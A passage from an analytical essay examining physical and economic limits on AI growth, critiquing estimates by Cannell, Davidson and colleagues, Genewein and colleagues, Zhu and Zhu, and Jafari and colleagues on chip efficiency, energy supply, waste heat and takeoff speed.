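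Cannell also infers that AGI will have to resemble the brain, because physics favours a brain-like design. He therefore thinks neuroscience and psychology could be more useful for making AI safe than abstract mathematics. His best evidence is the energy needed to move data. If a machine stores 10^15 bits of connection strengths in separate memory 3 centimetres away, then by his figure for wires, reading them all once takes 3 kilojoules, and reading them 100 times a second takes 300 kilowatts. The brain avoids this by storing each strength at the synapse that uses it. That is a good reason to put memory close to the processor, but a chip can do so without thinking like a person. Other designs might be just as efficient, and a less efficient one could still outperform a brain-like design if it had more power.

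Cannell still expects AI to transform the world, through mostly smooth growth that accelerates towards a singularity in about 2048, when growth becomes too fast to extrapolate. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is over whether a single system could pull far ahead of everyone else almost at once.

If Cannell is wrong about energy and the brain is six orders of magnitude from the limit, hardware has more room to improve, but a fast takeoff doesn't follow. Ordinary chips would still have the ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimated. To go much further, an AI would have to develop reversible circuits or switches that work at a thousandth of a volt, and then get factories to make them in enormous numbers. The time this took would limit the speed of takeoff.

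## How far computing could grow once AI designs and builds chips

Besides designing more efficient chips, AI could write better software or run the factories that make the chips. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates how far all three kinds of improvement could go if regulation and other human constraints did not interfere. The estimate is a factor of about 10^24 with energy captured on Earth, and 10^33 with the Sun's entire energy output. Forethought, a research organisation, published it as a rough note to get feedback, and the authors say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

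The factors measure effective compute, which counts better software as if it were more hardware. If a new training method gets the same result with a tenth of the computation, effective compute rises tenfold, or by one order of magnitude. Chip efficiency, on which Cannell based his case for a slow takeoff, accounts for only 6 of the 24 orders of magnitude.

### Three feedback loops

Each kind of improvement could feed back on itself. Better training software produces better AI, which can write still better software. If AI took over research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML (which makes the machines that print chips), it would get better chips to run on. Robots that mine materials and build chip factories would produce more chips, and AI running on those chips could design better robots.

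These loops would work at different speeds. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate the delays as follows.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Room for growth, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About 3 months to train a new model | 13 |
| Chip technology | Research and design in the chip industry | Months to adapt factories, then up to a year to print the chips | 6 |
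| Chip production | Mining, construction and factory work | Years to build a factory | 5 on Earth, 9 more in space |

The estimate of one year for printing chips is based on Nvidia's sales. Its revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months, so a year's output roughly equalled all the chips it had made before. The authors expect AI to take over software research first, because that work is entirely virtual, and chip production last, because it needs advanced robots. The delays could shorten as AI improves.

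### The estimate for software

To estimate how far software could improve, Davidson and colleagues put a human lifetime of learning at 10^24 FLOPs, which is what the brain would perform in 30 years at Carlsmith's central estimate. They assume that GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10^29 FLOPs to train and, once trained, would get as much from each operation as a person does. People would then learn 10^5 times as efficiently as GPT-6, so software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude.

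The estimate adds another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude because the brain is not the best possible learner. People spend little time on focused study, and much of the material they learn from is poor. They have to share ideas through language, and evolution found the brain's design by blind search. This brings the total to 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13. The later essay assumes 7 orders of magnitude of improvement over the brain, instead of 4 to 12, so its total is 12.

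The first five orders of magnitude depend on the estimate for the brain. If the brain computed at the upper bound set by its power supply, 30 years of learning would take more computation than the assumed training run, and the gap would disappear. The figure for GPT-6 also looks too high. Twenty sites of one gigawatt each, full of Rubin chips, would need three months to do 10^29 16-bit operations, so GPT-6 Astra probably used far less. If AI reached the level of the best people with 10^27 FLOPs, the gap to human learning would be three orders of magnitude instead of five. The other 4 to 12 orders of magnitude are a judgement about learning rather than a consequence of physical law.

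### Multiplying the hardware gains

Davidson and colleagues give two estimates of how much chip technology could improve. For present CMOS, they use Ho and colleagues' estimate of a 200-fold improvement. For any technology that erases bits, they divide Landauer's limit of 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule by ten erasures per 8-bit operation, which gives 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. They take today's figure as 10^13, so efficiency could rise three-million-fold, or by 6.5 orders of magnitude.

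The 200-fold improvement starts from an H100 at 16 bits, whereas the other figure starts from 10^13 operations per joule, about what a B200 achieves at 4 bits. This difference matters less than the assumption that each operation erases only ten bits. Carlsmith's figure of 512 erasures for an efficient digital multiplier would reduce the possible improvement to 59,000-fold. To erase only ten bits, the multiplier would have to undo its intermediate steps reversibly, so the estimate for irreversible computing already assumes partly reversible circuits.

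The production estimate starts from AI's share of the world's electricity, which the authors put at 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. They think this share could rise 100-fold, to between 10 and 30 per cent. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply 3,000-fold, for a combined increase of 300,000-fold, and collecting the Sun's whole output would multiply that by another billion. The table multiplies these figures without rounding them first.

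| Chips | Energy supply | Growth in computation |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible CMOS | As now | 200 times |
| Best possible CMOS | Solar power on Earth | 6 × 10^7 times |
| 512 erasures per operation | Solar power on Earth | 1.8 × 10^10 times |
| Ten erasures per operation | Solar power on Earth | 9 × 10^11 times |
| Best possible CMOS | The whole Sun | 6 × 10^16 times |
| Ten erasures per operation | The whole Sun | 9 × 10^20 times |

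Of the 21 orders of magnitude in the last row, present CMOS technology accounts for a little over two, and new kinds of chip would have to supply about four more. Energy captured on Earth accounts for between five and six, and energy from beyond Earth accounts for nine. Fully reversible computers could go further, but the authors give no figure for them.

### Electricity, factories and materials

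The world generates about 3.5 × 10^12 watts of electricity on average, so a share of 0.1 to 0.3 per cent is 3.5 to 10.5 gigawatts. AI probably uses more than this already. The single 1.2-gigawatt campus on Gurses's list would use 11 to 34 per cent of that amount. The final amount of power stays the same, so AI's growth since the estimate leaves less room for further growth.

A hundredfold increase would bring AI's power use to between 350 and 1,050 gigawatts, the output of several hundred large nuclear reactors. Nvidia's figures for a Rubin data centre imply 2.5 kilowatts per chip, so this much power could run 140 to 420 million chips. If each silicon wafer yields 30 chips and a chip lasts five years, factories would have to process 0.9 to 2.8 million wafers a year. One very large factory can process about 1.2 million, so two or three could make the processors, although the memory chips would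 need more factories. On these assumptions, building the power stations would be a larger job than building the chip factories.

The next 3,000-fold increase would require thousands of these factories. Silicon would not run out, since even seven thousand factories would use only about a million tonnes of wafers a year. Space for solar panels is a tighter limit. Multiplying today's electricity supply by 3,000 gives about 10^16 watts. To supply that, panels that were 30 per cent efficient would need 3.5 × 10^16 watts of sunlight. This is 29 per cent of what the Earth absorbs, so the panels would have to cover 29 per cent of its surface, an area as large as all the continents. If all energy use grew 3,000-fold, and not just electricity, the panels would need more sunlight than the Earth absorbs.

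The billionfold increase from space looks cautious by comparison, since the Sun gives off about 40 billion times 10^16 watts. But to use that power, robots would have to build most of the industry away from Earth.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list other constraints on growth, including supply chains, water, rare earths and suitable sites for data centres. They also warn about slow memory and slow links between chips. The estimate by Davidson and colleagues leaves out both because it measures chips only by operations per joule.

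### How much heat the Earth can shed

The Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. If people release additional heat, the planet warms until it radiates the same amount more. For a temperature rise ΔT, the extra heat is

P = λAΔT,

where A is the Earth's surface area, 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, and λ is the extra radiation per square metre for each degree of warming.

By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a simple black planet at the Earth's effective temperature of 255 kelvin would have a λ of 4σT^3, or 3.8 watts per square metre. On the real Earth, warming adds water vapour and melts ice, which both cause further warming. A common central estimate is that 3.9 watts per square metre eventually warm the Earth by 3 °C, so λ is about 1.3. One degree of warming then corresponds to

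1.3 × 5.1 × 10^14 × 1 = 6.6 × 10^14 watts.

This is about 35 times all the energy people now use. At the efficiency of a Rubin site, it would support about 10^27 16-bit operations a second, a trillion times Carlsmith's central estimate for one brain. So waste heat could not prevent AGI, but it could limit growth long afterwards.

Waste heat would limit growth at about the level that Davidson and colleagues give for production on Earth. Their 300,000-fold increase would raise AI's power use to between 1 × 10^15 and 3 × 10^15 watts. If all of that were new heat, it would warm the Earth by 1.6 to 4.8 °C. The limit would be lower if the electricity came from nuclear plants that turn a third of their heat into electricity. They generate three joules of heat for every joule of electricity, so one degree of warming would allow only 2.2 × 10^14 watts of computing.

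Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, predict that waste heat will be the main bottleneck for AI in the coming decades. If AI's power use started at 3.5 to 10.5 gigawatts and kept doubling every year, it would reach the one-degree level in 16 to 18 years, within the period they predict. But it would first pass the world's present electricity supply, after eight to ten years, and a shortage of power could stop the growth there.

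Zhu and Zhu treat the limit as a fixed rate of heating beyond which ecosystems collapse, but they give no value in watts. The Earth has no fixed maximum rate of heating, since a warmer planet radiates more heat. The limit depends on how much warming people are willing to accept, although ecosystems could change abruptly before the average temperature rises much.

They also consider solar power safe because it only redirects heat that the Earth would have absorbed anyway. That is true only if the panels are no darker than the surface they cover. If a panel reflects 10 per cent of the sunlight in a desert that would have reflected 35 per cent, an extra 25 per cent is absorbed. If the panel turns 30 per cent of the sunlight into electricity, it adds about 0.8 joules of heat per joule of electricity.

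Their main remedy is to use AI to remove waste elsewhere, for example by finding better routes for cargo ships. They argue that if each joule of computing saved ten joules, more AI would cool the planet. This could work at first, but all human energy use comes to 3 per cent of the one-degree allowance, so eliminating all of it would free little of that allowance for AI on that scale.

Moving computers into orbit would keep their heat away from the Earth, though Zhu and Zhu rightly count the heat from the launches against this benefit. If each launch burned 1,000 tonnes of methane, the 200 to 370 flights needed for a 1.2-gigawatt campus would release 1 to 1.9 × 10^16 joules. The campus would give off that much heat in three to six months, so putting it in orbit would reduce the total heat released on Earth if it ran for longer than that. Genewein and colleagues identify other drawbacks of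 orbital data centres, such as damage to the ozone layer and a higher risk of collisions.

### Physical limits in growth forecasts

Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, ask how AI might develop from human-level AGI to superintelligence, which they define as a system that outperforms large groups of experts at nearly everything. They cite Landauer's principle, Bremermann's limit, the Bekenstein bound and the speed of light to show that a superintelligence would not be all-powerful. But they acknowledge that it is hard to tell from these limits whether such a system could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing.

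The limits do not affect their forecast of computing power either. They multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for computation per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10, so ten more years at that rate would raise effective compute 10^10-fold.

Electricity would limit growth much sooner. Over ten years, the two hardware trends would multiply physical computation by 550,000. Even if chips became 40 per cent more efficient each year, AI would need 19,000 times as much power. Its demand would rise from 3.5 to 10.5 gigawatts to 67 to 200 terawatts, which is 3.5 to 10.5 times humanity's current total energy use. Genewein and colleagues also consider a case in which spending stops growing. The cost of running a given AI system would still fall at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in ten years, without such an expansion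 of the power supply.

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, put physical limits directly into a growth model. They ask whether an AI's capability, I, could become infinite in a finite time. In their model, it grows no faster than

dI/dt = Φ(I) × φ,

where φ is the rate at which the hardware can process information and Φ describes how existing capability speeds up further improvement. Landauer's principle caps φ at σP/(kT ln 2), where P is the usable power and σ is the most capability an AI can gain per bit erased. Bremermann's limit also caps the processing rate, and memory and data links can lower it further. They prove that capability cannot become infinite in a finite time if φ is finite and Φ grows no faster than in proportion to I.

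The proof requires φ to be finite, but any finite value will do, so the theorem would still hold if Landauer's limit were a billion times higher. The result depends on Φ, which the physical limits do not determine. Suppose that Φ(I) = I², φ = 1 and I starts at 1. Then I = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1 even though the hardware never exceeds its cap. Reducing φ to 10^-9 would only delay this until t = 10^9.

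Ruling out infinite capability is also a weak guarantee of safety. If capability doubled every day for a year, it would grow by a factor of about 10^110, and this would still not be a singularity under the model. Davidson and colleagues assume that growth must end somewhere, so the important question for them is how far away the limit is. Jafari and colleagues do not calculate that distance.

### Speed, cost and ability

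How fast AI would approach the ceiling depends on whether each improvement makes the next one quicker. Davidson and colleagues expect progress to accelerate if doubling the research effort more than doubles the result. For software, their central estimate is 1.2 doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

The time needed to reach the same ceiling depends heavily on how much efficiency improves with each doubling of total research effort. Suppose AI does all the research, its research effort grows in step with its efficiency, and the first doubling of efficiency takes three months. Thirteen orders of magnitude are 43 doublings. If each doubling of total effort produces 1.2 doublings of efficiency, each efficiency doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the one before, and all 43 take a little over two years. If it produces 0.8, each efficiency doubling takes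 19 per cent longer than the one before, and all 43 take about 2,300 years.

The faster case also leaves out the delays. Its last doubling would take less than a day, but training a new model takes about three months. Davidson and colleagues reply that developers can test some improvements to an already trained model within a day, and that such improvements can help as much as 5 to 30 times more training computation would. They think effective compute could conceivably end up doubling every day or so, about 100 times as fast as in recent years. For chip production, they cite fruit flies, whose population, and therefore total number of brains, can double in days. They concede that general-purpose chips might take longer to make than fly brains.

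They put the chance of accelerating progress at about 50 per cent if AI takes over only software research, 75 per cent if it also takes over chip research, and 90 per cent if it takes over production too. These odds leave out regulation and conflict. In one scenario they find plausible, software improves about a thousandfold very quickly, then its improvement slows, and further progress has to wait for new chips and factories.

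Another objection is that later tenfold increases may take far more work than earlier ones. This is true of production, because each tenfold increase means adding nine times the existing capacity. Davidson and colleagues answer that the workforce would grow too, since twice as many robots can build twice as much. They admit that scarce materials could take more and more work to extract, but note that innovation has more than made up for this in the past. Their argument is weakest near the limit, where a workforce of any size would run out of places to put solar panels.

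Research also gets harder. Genewein and colleagues cite economists who found that keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They answer that a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers within hours if it moved computers from other work, or within weeks if it had to install new ones. But more researchers cannot speed up every experiment, and Genewein and colleagues accept that building better chips will still take time. Davidson and colleagues report that each doubling of chip research effort has historically given about five doublings of computation per dollar, but they expect fewer as chips approach physical limits.

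More computation may also bring smaller and smaller gains in ability. Davidson and colleagues partly allow for this by estimating that each step as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has taken about 1,000 times as much effective compute as the last. If that continues, software improvements of 13 orders of magnitude would give about four such steps. The 6 × 10^7-fold growth available from CMOS chips and solar power on Earth would give between two and three, and the 9 × 10^20-fold growth in the last row of the table would give only seven. Davidson and colleagues offer no evidence that the relationship holds over such a range.

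Genewein and colleagues leave open how much AI would gain from extra computing power. They note that for some problems it helps very little without a better method. But even if individual systems stopped improving at about human level, more computers could run millions of copies. They expect large groups of copies to achieve more than any single copy, as companies and research institutes achieve more than any one person, but they do not know for which tasks this would work.
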